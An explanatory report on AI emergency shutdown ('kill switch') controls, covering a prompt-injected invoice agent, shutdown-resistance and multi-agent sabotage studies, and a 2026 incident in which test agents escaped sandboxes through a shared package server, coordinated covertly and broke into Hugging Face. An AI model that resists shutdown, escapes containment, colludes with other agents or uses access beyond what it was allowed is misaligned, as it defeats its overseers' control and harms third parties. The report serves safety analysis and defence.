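# Why AI emergency shutdown controls need independent testing, monitoring and other safeguards

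## What an emergency shutdown control is and what it depends on

An emergency shutdown control is any technical means of quickly halting an artificial intelligence (AI) system or cutting off its access to the things it acts on. Newspapers and legislators usually call it a "kill switch". It may be a command that suspends a customer's account, a script that cancels access keys or a breaker in a data centre. There is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, and an operator may need several of these controls at once because the strongest AI systems run across many computers.

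Most of the concern is about agents. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, only turns input into output. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, software that gives it memory, tools and instructions so it can act over many steps. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm when a person acts on it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the examples of an agent that liquidates a portfolio and one that erases a filesystem.

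Legislators had considered how to stop AI systems before 2026. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Two events in the summer of 2026 made the subject urgent. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. Perez points out that the first stop was an export-control measure and the second was a private firm's self-defence, so neither rested on a body of law made for AI. Also in July, members of Congress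 introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act".

### The forms a shutdown takes

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices. The company gives it access to the accounts mailbox and the purchase-order database, along with a credential (a digital key) for the bank's payment system. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and tells the bank to pay. Then a fraudster sends an invoice with instructions hidden in its text, and the agent follows them and starts to replace suppliers' account numbers with the fraudster's. The company can intervene in ways that range from mild to drastic.

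| Form of shutdown | What it means for the invoice agent | What may carry on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | The agent can make only five payments an hour | Fraudulent payments, at a slower rate |
| Suspending a capability | The payment tool goes dead; the agent can still read and match invoices | Changes to supplier records |
| Revoking credentials | The bank no longer accepts the agent's key | The agent itself, and payments the bank has already accepted |
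| Isolating from the network | No traffic passes in or out of the agent's machine | Work on that machine, and copies elsewhere |
| Halting processes | The running program ends | Queued payments, and any scheduler that restarts the program |
| Cutting power | The machines go dark, with everything else on them | Copies in other data centres |
| Withholding chip authorization (a proposal) | The chips under the model refuse to run | Work on chips without the mechanism |

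The milder shutdown controls cause little disruption, so an operator can use them on weak evidence. The drastic ones reach further and stop legitimate work too. Anthropic's withdrawal of June 12 shows what happens when no sufficiently narrow control exists. The order concerned foreign nationals, but the company's only control applied to all its users.

Some vendors now sell shutdown controls that let an operator choose how much to stop. With Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce-owned MuleSoft, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. According to Axios, MuleSoft claims that the shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios reports no outside test of this claim.

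Revoking an agent's credentials can stop its actions without anyone finding the computer on which it runs. An agent with a large task often starts sub-agents for parts of it and gives them credentials derived from its own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical architecture for governing agents in which cancelling one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of the sub-agents. This does not invalidate credentials the agent obtained elsewhere, such as a password left in an email. *Law at the Speed of AI* also describes a related technique in OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents inside a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). OpenShell issues new credentials whenever a sandbox restarts, so the old ones stop working, and if an operator deletes the sandbox, a frozen agent inside it cannot resume.

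The most far-reaching form of shutdown control exists only as a proposal. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, describes a security module on every high-performance AI chip in a data centre. The module would check that the chip has valid, up-to-date software and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence, which is a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time. If either were missing, the module would block the chip. Shutdown controls usually depend on someone sending a stop command, but this one would also stop a chip if a required licence was not renewed.

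CNAS was mainly concerned with export controls, particularly chips smuggled to buyers the US government wants to exclude, and treated enforcing future agreements on AI training as a later use. Many of the parts already exist in commercial chips, but their makers did not typically design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS estimated that hardening them would take at least 18 months and up to four years. A licence may also act too slowly in an emergency. If licences run for thirty days, a chip could keep computing for most of a month after the regulator decides against renewal, unless the module also obeys an immediate order. When a licence lapses, the chip stops all work, including harmless work.

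### Five steps from danger to recovery

An emergency stop of any kind works only if people detect the danger, decide to act, give a command that reaches the system, confirm that everything has stopped, and then manage the recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the remark that one can always switch a computer off: that people identify the dangerous activity in time, that it sits in components they can reach, and that interrupting it does not create a greater hazard. These conditions often hold, especially for a system with clear boundaries and a rehearsed shutdown procedure. But even with the invoice agent, which is close to the most favourable case, any step from detection to recovery can go wrong.

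The company first has to detect the problem. The agent's own log may look normal, since every payment matches an order and goes to the account number on file, even though the number on file has been changed. The company therefore needs a signal from a record that the agent cannot write to, such as the bank's list of new payees. Without one, it will find out when a supplier calls about a missing payment, perhaps weeks later.

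Someone then has to decide whether to stop all payments. Even on a Friday evening, there must be a person on duty who has the authority to do this and knows it. The decision can be hard because a false trip, meaning a shutdown when none was needed, leaves honest suppliers unpaid. Even when the decision is easy, people may not act. Perez uses the red button beside an escalator as an example of the simplest kind of stop, because the hazard is plain and nobody needs permission to press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Although the stop button was beside them and marked as the law requires, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later.

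The command must work without the agent's cooperation. If a clerk types "stop" into the agent's message window, an agent that is already following the wrong instructions may not obey. Cancelling its key at the bank works whatever the agent does next. The command must also cover everything else that can make payments, including sub-agents and the second copy of the agent that the company set up for a subsidiary and half forgot.

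Pressing a stop button is not enough, because someone must also confirm that the system has stopped. Machine designers have long had a procedure for this. The international standard ISO 12100, which Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces in identical form, calls for the means to disconnect a machine from all its power supplies, lock the disconnecting switches, release or restrain any stored energy, and then verify that these actions worked. Stored energy matters because a raised press can fall after the power is off. Similarly, the payments that the invoice agent scheduled for Monday morning will go out even after the agent is shut down, so the person checking should ask the bank about them, not the agent.

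Recovery means recalling whatever money the bank can, paying the genuine invoices by hand, keeping the logs for the investigators, and finding the poisoned invoice before anyone restarts the agent, which would otherwise read it again. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the ISO standard on emergency stops also known as ISO 13850, requires that a person reset the stop deliberately and that the reset not restart the machine. Anthropic's models came back in a comparable way, in stages, with worldwide access from July 1, after the company had trained a classifier (a filter model) to block the bypass the government had cited. Perez notes that existing legal provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of conditional reopening.

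Perez also tried to count how often stops happen. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded reported AI harms under a protocol fixed in advance, and the analysis found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agents and physical harms, and mostly legal or institutional capacity for informational, economic and societal harms. The 80 percent figure suggests that the full sequence is uncommon in practice, but it is not a failure rate for shutdown controls, because a stop that works before anyone comes to harm may never appear in a collection of harms, and many of the systems involved may have had no control to fail.

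### The rule from machinery safety

Factory engineers decided decades ago how the emergency stop ranks among safety measures. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the original edition of ISO 12100, sets the order in which designers must reduce risk. First, they change the machine to remove or reduce the hazard. Next, they fit safeguards, chiefly guards (physical barriers) and protective devices, such as a sensor that detects a hand in the danger zone. Last, they provide warnings and instructions for the remaining risks. The emergency stop belongs to a residual group of "complementary protective measures", which are separate from all of these but which the standard places alongside the safeguards in the second step.

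ISO 13850 says that the emergency stop complements a machine's safeguards and "shall not be applied as a substitute" for them or for other safety functions. The standard's earlier edition (ISO, 1996) had already ruled out using the stop as a substitute and described it as a backup measure, for instance in case of failure.

An emergency stop does nothing until a hazard has appeared and a person has noticed it and acted, so it cannot prevent harm that occurs before then. In contrast, a fixed guard keeps hands away from a blade whether or not anyone is paying attention, and an interlocking guard stops the machine when somebody opens it.

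A little arithmetic shows how much this matters for the invoice agent. Suppose that it makes one payment a minute, of $500 on average, and that after the fraudster's message every payment goes astray. The loss is then

loss = $500 × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes for the command to take effect).

If detection takes three hours, the decision half an hour and the command one minute, the company loses $105,500. A perfect, instantaneous button would save $500 of that. Halving the detection time would save $45,000. A limit of $20,000 a day, which the bank enforces and the agent cannot change, would stop the losses after 40 minutes, before anyone noticed the problem. These figures are invented, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. As long as noticing the problem and deciding to act take far longer than pressing the button, a better button prevents very little of the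 loss.

The rule against relying on an emergency stop applies, if anything, more strongly to AI than to machines. ISO requires that a single human action trigger a machine's emergency stop, that the stop create no additional hazards, and that the person at the button not have to weigh the consequences before pressing it. Where a stop cannot be made quick and free of new hazards, ISO 12100 advises the designer to question whether an emergency stop is the best solution. An AI agent that runs payroll or helps operate a hospital will often fail these tests, because other people depend on its work and stopping it causes harm. Unlike a factory machine, a capable agent may also work around an interruption or resist it, which Perez regards as what is new about stopping AI.

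### The safeguards that go with the stop

In AI safety, the word "safeguard" is used broadly for any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Developers call a design layered, or defence in depth, when it combines several safeguards so that more than one must fail before harm occurs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists interruptibility as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The others include least privilege (giving an agent only the access that its task requires), runtime assurance and human oversight. According to the paper, the practices behind the ten principles differ considerably in maturity, and no single actor can ensure the safety of agents because responsibility is spread across developers, the businesses that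 deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects.

Three kinds of safeguard affect the shutdown control most directly. One is containment, which limits the networks, credentials, data and tools a system can reach. The bank's daily limit is a small example of containment. Like the guard on the machine, it works even when nobody is watching.

In runtime monitoring, people or software watch a running system for dangerous behaviour. This is the first of the five steps and, by the arithmetic above, usually the slowest.

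Independent evaluation is testing by people who do not answer to the developer whose system or safeguard is being tested. A company can find out whether its shutdown control reaches a forgotten second copy of the AI system through a planned drill or in a real emergency. Outside testers have less reason than the company's own staff to leave an inconvenient copy out of the drill.

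## Why a shutdown command may not stop an AI system

Once people decide to shut a system down, the command still has to reach every part of it that can do harm, and someone has to confirm that it did. How hard this is depends mostly on where the system runs. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that a stop in a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy", since the operator can pull a plug or block internet access. A worldwide stop might mean shutting down the internet.

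### Copies, substitutes and weights

Developers usually run many copies of a popular model in several data centres so that a power failure in one does not interrupt the service. The Indian Express (2026) lists these centres' backup systems among the reasons a shutdown is hard. Backup software generally cannot distinguish an emergency stop from a breakdown. An operator typically sets a target number of copies, say 200, and the software starts a new copy whenever one stops. Stopping the copies one at a time therefore does not work. The operator has to set the target to zero in every region and turn off whatever sends traffic to a standby site.

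The more installations a shutdown command has to reach, the more likely it is to miss one. Suppose a system runs in 50 separate installations and the command has a 99 percent chance of reaching each. If the failures are independent, the chance of reaching all of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, so in roughly two emergencies out of five at least one installation would keep running. Failures may also cluster, because one outdated inventory can omit several installations. The person confirming the shutdown should check it against a record that someone else keeps, such as the cloud provider's bills, which will include the machines the company forgot.

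In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) regard shutdown as fairly straightforward if an AI system stays in data centres. If it has spread to personal computers or to a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), finding it may be effectively impossible, and they are unsure whether any method of shutting it down would work. The approaches they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, both of which would do great damage. They also propose measures to stop a system from spreading, such as strict identity checks by cloud companies and online financial services, so that a runaway agent could not easily rent machines.

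An agent can also keep running after its model is shut down. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that if the harness (the code that connects the agent to a model) loses its connection to OpenAI, it can switch to Anthropic, then to a model in a private cloud, then to a Chinese one. A harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere on the internet, so Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

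A shutdown command cannot guarantee that an agent will stop, because its harness (the software that runs the model) may switch to another provider's model. In ordinary cases, the risk is smaller than this suggests. The harness cannot call another provider without an account there, and an agent that pays invoices cannot pay anyone without the bank's key, whichever model it uses. The substitute model may also be too weak for the task, although often it will not be. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one software exploit demonstrated in the report that led to the June order.

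Companies have good reasons to make AI models replaceable. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* and an article on the legal-news site Mondaq both advise businesses to be able to change to another AI provider if theirs becomes unavailable. Within its own service, Anthropic similarly sends requests that Fable 5's filters block to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Switching helps if the fault lies in the first model, but if it lies in what the agent has read, as with the fraudster's invoice, the second model reads the same instructions and carries on. A harness therefore needs to distinguish an emergency stop from an outage and switch models only after an outage.

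Some models are outside their developer's control. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and thieves can copy weights that are kept private. In both cases the developer has no account to suspend. Barnett and colleagues say that preventing use then becomes very challenging, and most of their remedies apply earlier: better security for the weights, access for a limited set of users, and limits on the release of dangerous models. They also mention models that run only on particular hardware, but say that no working prototype exists. Mondaq adds that a shutdown control on a user's own device works only if the device can be reached remotely and the user has not disabled the control.

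A country's shutdown command also may not reach AI systems abroad. The UK government rejected a kill-switch amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, arguing that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere, according to *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion article by an officer of the software vendor ThoughtSpot. Helen Toner, who directs a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, says in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that some AI systems run on computing power outside US jurisdiction.

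### A payment already on its way

Payments that the invoice agent has already scheduled are harder to stop than the agent itself. Suppose that at 3 p.m. on Friday it sends the bank a file of 40 payments due on Monday, four of them to accounts the fraudster controls. At 4 p.m. the company notices, cancels the agent's key and ends the program. The bank checked the key when it accepted the file and usually will not check it again on Monday, so all 40 payments are still due to go out.

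To stop the bad payments, someone with a valid credential must send the bank a cancellation before its cut-off time. If the agent's key was the company's only connection to the bank, revoking it also locks the company out, and staff will have to try to reach the bank by telephone on a Friday evening. Giving a member of staff a separate credential avoids this. The company must also decide whether to cancel the whole file, which would leave 36 honest suppliers waiting for their money, or only the four bad payments, which it would first have to identify.

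Once the money reaches the fraudster's account, the company can only ask for it back, and the fraudster has probably moved it. Instant payments arrive within seconds, so no command to the agent could come in time. If nobody corrects the altered supplier records, the company's ordinary accounting software will pay the fraudster again next month, with no AI involved. Confirming this shutdown therefore includes comparing the supplier list with a copy from before the fraudster's message arrived.

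The same thing can happen with an order to a factory or a trade on a stock exchange. Barnett and colleagues recommend circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains to contain failures that AI systems trigger. These breakers work on the receiving side, so they work even if no one has stopped the sender.

### When an attacker has the switch

A control that can halt an important system would be a useful target for attackers. The Indian Express reports a concern that a software kill switch could make AI systems more vulnerable to hackers, as people have feared with kill switches and back doors in smartphones. The newspaper gives no case of an attacker seizing an AI shutdown control, so the concern rests for now on a reasonable analogy.

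An attacker could trigger the shutdown switch, perhaps to extort money from a company that depends on the system, or to take down a network's AI defenses just before breaking in. An attacker could also secretly disable the switch so that it fails when the operator needs it. Protecting against one of these attacks can make the other easier. If two people must approve a shutdown, a thief with one stolen password cannot trigger it, but a real emergency stop takes longer, and an attacker who locks either person out can block it. One compromise is to let a single person on duty suspend one agent and to require a second approval only for a stop that affects everyone. Whatever the arrangement, the agent should have no access to the credentials that operate the switch.

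### Whether the model has to cooperate

A typed "stop" command works only if the AI agent complies, whereas cancelling the key it uses to access the bank does not require its cooperation. Less obviously, a shutdown script also depends on cooperation if it runs on a machine where the agent can edit files, because the agent could change the script. A limit of five payments an hour depends on cooperation if it is only written in the agent's instructions, but not if the bank enforces it.

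Researchers have tried to make cooperative shutdown more dependable by training models to accept it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes the goal as an agent that shuts down on request in the relevant circumstances, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition rules out the trivial solution of an agent that does nothing.

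This takes some work because an agent built to achieve a goal can have a reason to avoid being stopped. Let *U* be the value to the agent of carrying on and *P* the value of being shut down. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, the probability that someone presses it is *g*. If it interferes, the probability falls to *f*. Then

expected gain from interfering = (*g* − *f*) × (*U* − *P*),

which is positive whenever the agent prefers carrying on. If the invoice agent scores 100 for finishing a batch and nothing if stopped, and could cut the chance of a stop from 50 percent to 10 percent, interfering gains it 40 points. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of this result in 2024. One of his assumptions is that the agent is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button and cares only about what follows. Thorstad does not think every agent need be like that.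 He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something unmentionable it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. Training for shutdown aims at something similar, an agent for which the request itself changes what it prefers to do.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad reviews a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained exactly how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that unclear requests explain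 much of the resistance, and notes that the study tested only one task, with nothing harmful at stake.

Groups of agents may behave differently from single ones. In *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (September 2026), Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff tested 17 models. Financial Express reports that they found interference with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 percent of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs. A controlled test does not show that AI systems in ordinary use would resist a real shutdown or could defeat a properly designed one.

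In the "off-switch game", a standard theoretical model of AI shutdown, an agent that is unsure what people want has an incentive to defer to a person who wants to switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) that agents that would each accept shutdown on their own can fail to do so as a group when they respond strategically to one another. A developer that has tested each agent separately therefore cannot assume that the group will stop.

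Training an agent to cooperate with shutdown has some advantages over an external stop. A cooperative agent can reverse a half-finished transaction and list the sub-agents it has started, and it will not look for a way around the controls in the hours before anyone notices a problem. But developers still need a stop that works without the agent's cooperation, because training can fail. The training may not hold in situations unlike those the developer tested, or when an attacker's instructions have misled the agent, and anyone with a copy of the weights may be able to remove it with further training. Thorstad also argues that the technical solutions proposed so far have a high "safety tax", meaning they make the model perform worse, which gives developers a reason to use less of them.

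### The suspension of June 2026

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is good evidence that a developer can stop a model it hosts. Anthropic had released both on June 9. The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company had cut off all customers by the next day. Anthropic later had to restore access separately on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which implies that the shutdown had covered copies in many data centres, including some that belonged to other companies.

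Conditions were favourable, though, because the developer controlled access to the models and, as far as anyone has reported, nobody was running a stolen copy and no agent was trying to stay online. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted product within about a day. It is weaker evidence that a company could stop an agent in the middle of an attack in time, since the agent might do most of its damage in the first hour.

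Most users went without Fable 5 for nearly nineteen days, until July 1. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that around 100 US organisations regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The National Security Agency also reportedly lost access to Mythos, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*. Customers were unlikely to be compensated, because Anthropic's standard terms, which Mondaq quotes, exclude liability for losses from a suspension.

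Mondaq illustrates the business cost with an accountancy practice that uses an AI agent to take on new clients. The practice might tolerate a few days without the agent, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. In June the damage was probably smaller than one would expect from the number of users, because Fable 5 was only three days old and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Withdrawing a model that businesses had relied on for a year would cost them far more.

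Whether this was a false trip is in dispute. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that less capable models could find the same software flaws. It also reports that government researchers who tested both the old and the new safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. The Commerce Department said it lifted the controls because Anthropic had taken steps to address the risks. Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own account, but outsiders could check its comparison with other models. Some of the disruption has outlasted the suspension. The new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

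The possibility of a false trip affects when people use a shutdown control. Suppose that a shutdown costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and prevents harm *H* if it is. An operator who thinks the danger is real with probability *p* should stop the system when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *H*.

If the possible harm is $20 million and a shutdown costs $1 million, a 5 percent chance of harm justifies stopping. If the shutdown costs $10 million, the operator should wait until the chance reaches 50 percent. The harm continues while the operator gathers that much evidence, so an expensive shutdown tends to come late even when the operator is careful and honest.

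An operator will delay even longer when other people would suffer most of the harm. If it would bear only a tenth of the $20 million, its *H* is $2 million. It will then delay the $1 million shutdown until danger is 50% likely, and it will never choose the $10 million one, however certain the danger. Vermeer makes this point, saying that operators who are not liable for failing to use a kill switch may have no rational reason ever to use it. The same reasoning suggests that someone who bears little of the cost of a shutdown may order one too early. In June the government gave the order, but Anthropic and its customers bore most of the cost. Anthropic says the only evidence it had received by then was verbal.

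### Whether a partial stop is worth having

Critics see these difficulties as reasons to give up on kill switches. The Indian Express reports that most experts consider them impractical, though it cites no survey, and adds that an abrupt shutdown could disrupt power grids and financial systems that depend on AI. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* dismisses the bill before Congress as inspired by science fiction. Derek Bambauer, a colleague of Nguyen's, told USA Today that the bill could make foreign AI systems more attractive and that a shutdown could take away AI tools that help find and fix insecure software.

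The TechRadar article raises a more practical objection. A large organisation may run thousands of models and agents on shared infrastructure, so shutting everything down because one agent misbehaves can do more damage than the agent would. The article instead proposes mapping which credentials and network paths each agent can use and revoking one system's access without affecting the rest. Revoking an agent's access is also an emergency shutdown control, though a narrow one, so the objection is a strong argument against relying on broad switches alone.

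Few organisations seem ready for even the narrow kind of shutdown. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79 percent said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so it has an interest in the result, but it had forecast a lower figure of 60 percent.

Most defenders of shutdown controls do not claim that they would stop everything. Toner agrees that no single kill switch can solve the problem, but she expects emergency shutdowns at several layers to help with some kinds of incident. How much a partial stop helps depends on the harm. If 1,000 copies of an agent are sending fraudulent messages and the operator can stop 900, the fraud falls by 90 percent while investigators look for the rest. If the remaining 100 copies can start new ones and double in number every day,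 they will be back to 1,000 in a little over three days, which may still give banks enough time to warn their customers and block the accounts involved. But stopping 999 copies may achieve very little if the last one holds a password to the controls of a chemical plant, because the danger then depends on whether any copy can reach those controls.

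## Limits on access, and how they failed in July 2026

Containment determines whether a stray copy can reach the controls of a chemical plant. It prevents harm before anyone has decided to stop anything, and it makes a later shutdown easier to check. If the invoice agent can reach only the mailbox, the order database and the bank, it can't have left anything behind outside those three places.

### What an operator can limit

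On August 20, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, published interim advice for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the advice starts with how much autonomy the job needs, because an agent that only makes suggestions can do less damage than one with access to live systems. The agent should then get only the permissions its task requires. The invoice agent, for example, might be allowed to pay suppliers on file but not to change their account numbers. The fraudster's message would then achieve very little, because the agent could not carry out the request.

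Credentials should also expire quickly, so that a thief who finds an old one can do little with it. The NCSC recommends that, where possible, a proxy (an intermediary program) add the credential to each request so that the agent never sees it. The agent could still misuse the credential through the proxy but could not copy it to another machine.

The NCSC recommends blocking all network connections except those on an approved list. Its four-level scale runs from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model hosted locally. For the riskiest work, it prefers a disconnected environment where the operator has installed all the tools and information beforehand. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the agent, its supporting systems and the model should run separately where possible.

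A person should approve some actions before an agent takes them, especially irreversible ones. The first payment to a new account should need approval, for example, but reading an invoice should not. Approval works best when requests are rare, because a clerk approving 300 payments a day will probably stop reading them. The NCSC also warns against relying on prompts alone to limit what an agent does, and notes that an agent on a long task can lose important constraints when its software compresses the record of earlier work.

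An operator can widen access in stages as the controls prove reliable. The NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when people are watching, before letting agents work at night and at weekends. Joint guidance from the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, and its partners also recommends deploying agents gradually and reassessing them as threats change.

Automatic limits can halt one activity while the rest of the system keeps running. For example, the company's accounting software could block changes to supplier records after three in an hour, while still paying everyone whose details have not changed. Such a limit acts within seconds because it does not depend on working out what the agent is trying to do. A false alarm causes little disruption, since only the record changes have to wait for a clerk.

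The NCSC still wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" at once. It says that stopping the agent's program may not be enough, and that emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut communication between agents and the infrastructure running their models. An agent consults its model before each new action, so cutting this link stops it from planning further, even if nobody can find the machine its harness runs on. But ordinary programs the agent has already started will keep running, and credentials it has copied will still work. A harness with an account at another provider may also switch models, so the operator needs to cut network access as well.

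### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills to decide what safeguards they need. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into software with a known flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters it applies to customers for this test, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do, and relied on containment instead.

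According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026, each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. The agents could install software packages from an internal server, which fetched the packages from outside. Many of the sandboxes used the same credential for that server.

This containment first failed in May, during training. On May 12 an agent that could not find a file left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. By May 26 agents had reached the internet through the server. An internal team noticed some of this around that time, but the leaders who handled the later incidents did not know how much the agents were communicating.

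On June 26 agents gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI's security software raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Responders discovered the administrator-level compromise only on July 5, after heavy agent activity had brought the server down late on July 4. They took the server offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials, then rebuilt the server with tighter controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

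The tests resumed on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8 (all times are UTC), agents were back on the internet, and later that day they set up a new message board.

Much of what is known about the following days comes from two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them found the board. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

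Most of the trouble began with tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. The agents had found a way to work out the hidden text without breaking into anything, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

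On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on Saturday, July 11, agents obtained internal credentials from Hugging Face's servers, and at 16:07 they ran their first command there. In under 13 hours they went from access to one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers). Over the weekend they ran code on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The main actor was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

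Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, according to the summary of the company's timeline on Dubach's website. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On July 16 it announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

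OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. At the time, OpenAI's agents were still active inside its own research network. Security software flagged unusual use of credentials there at 12:03 on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, so the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

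Shutting down the research model took longer, and showed that even a company that hosts its own models and is looking for every copy can miss one. OpenAI's staff reported by July 23 that they had stopped all work involving that family of models, but they then found another, little-used version and shut it down on July 29.

### Which safeguards failed

The table shows what each safeguard did. This account comes largely from OpenAI, because the agreed scope of the outside investigation excluded how well the safeguards worked.

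| Safeguard | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A separate sandbox for each agent | Failed | Agents gained control outside their sandboxes on July 9 |
| No direct internet access | Failed | The controls refused direct connections, but agents got out through the package server in May and again in July |
| Isolation of agents from one another | Failed | Agents left messages on the package server from May 12 |
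| A separate, narrow credential for each agent | Absent until July 5–6 | Many sandboxes shared one credential |
| Customer filters, standard instructions and automatic review of risky actions | Absent | OpenAI ran the tests without them |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Absent | OpenAI used it elsewhere, but not on these tests |
| Security alarms | Present, then too late | Alarms on June 27 and July 5 preceded the attack; the next came on July 19 |
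| A decision to stop | Failed, then too late | Staff let the run continue on June 27, restarted testing on July 7 and stopped it on July 19 |
| Hugging Face's own cut-off | Worked late | It ended the intrusion about two days after agents entered the live systems |

The package server accounts for three of these failures. The agents were permitted to use it and needed it for ordinary work, but it indirectly connected every sandbox that could reach it to the internet and to the other sandboxes. Cutting direct internet access therefore isolated the sandboxes less than it seemed to. The NCSC's strictest arrangement, with the packages installed in advance and no outside connection, would have removed this route. It would also have made the tests less convenient, and OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

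Least privilege could not have prevented all of the unauthorized access, because the agents found the most useful credentials online instead of getting them from OpenAI. Shorter lifetimes for those credentials would have helped, but the companies that issued them would have had to set those limits.

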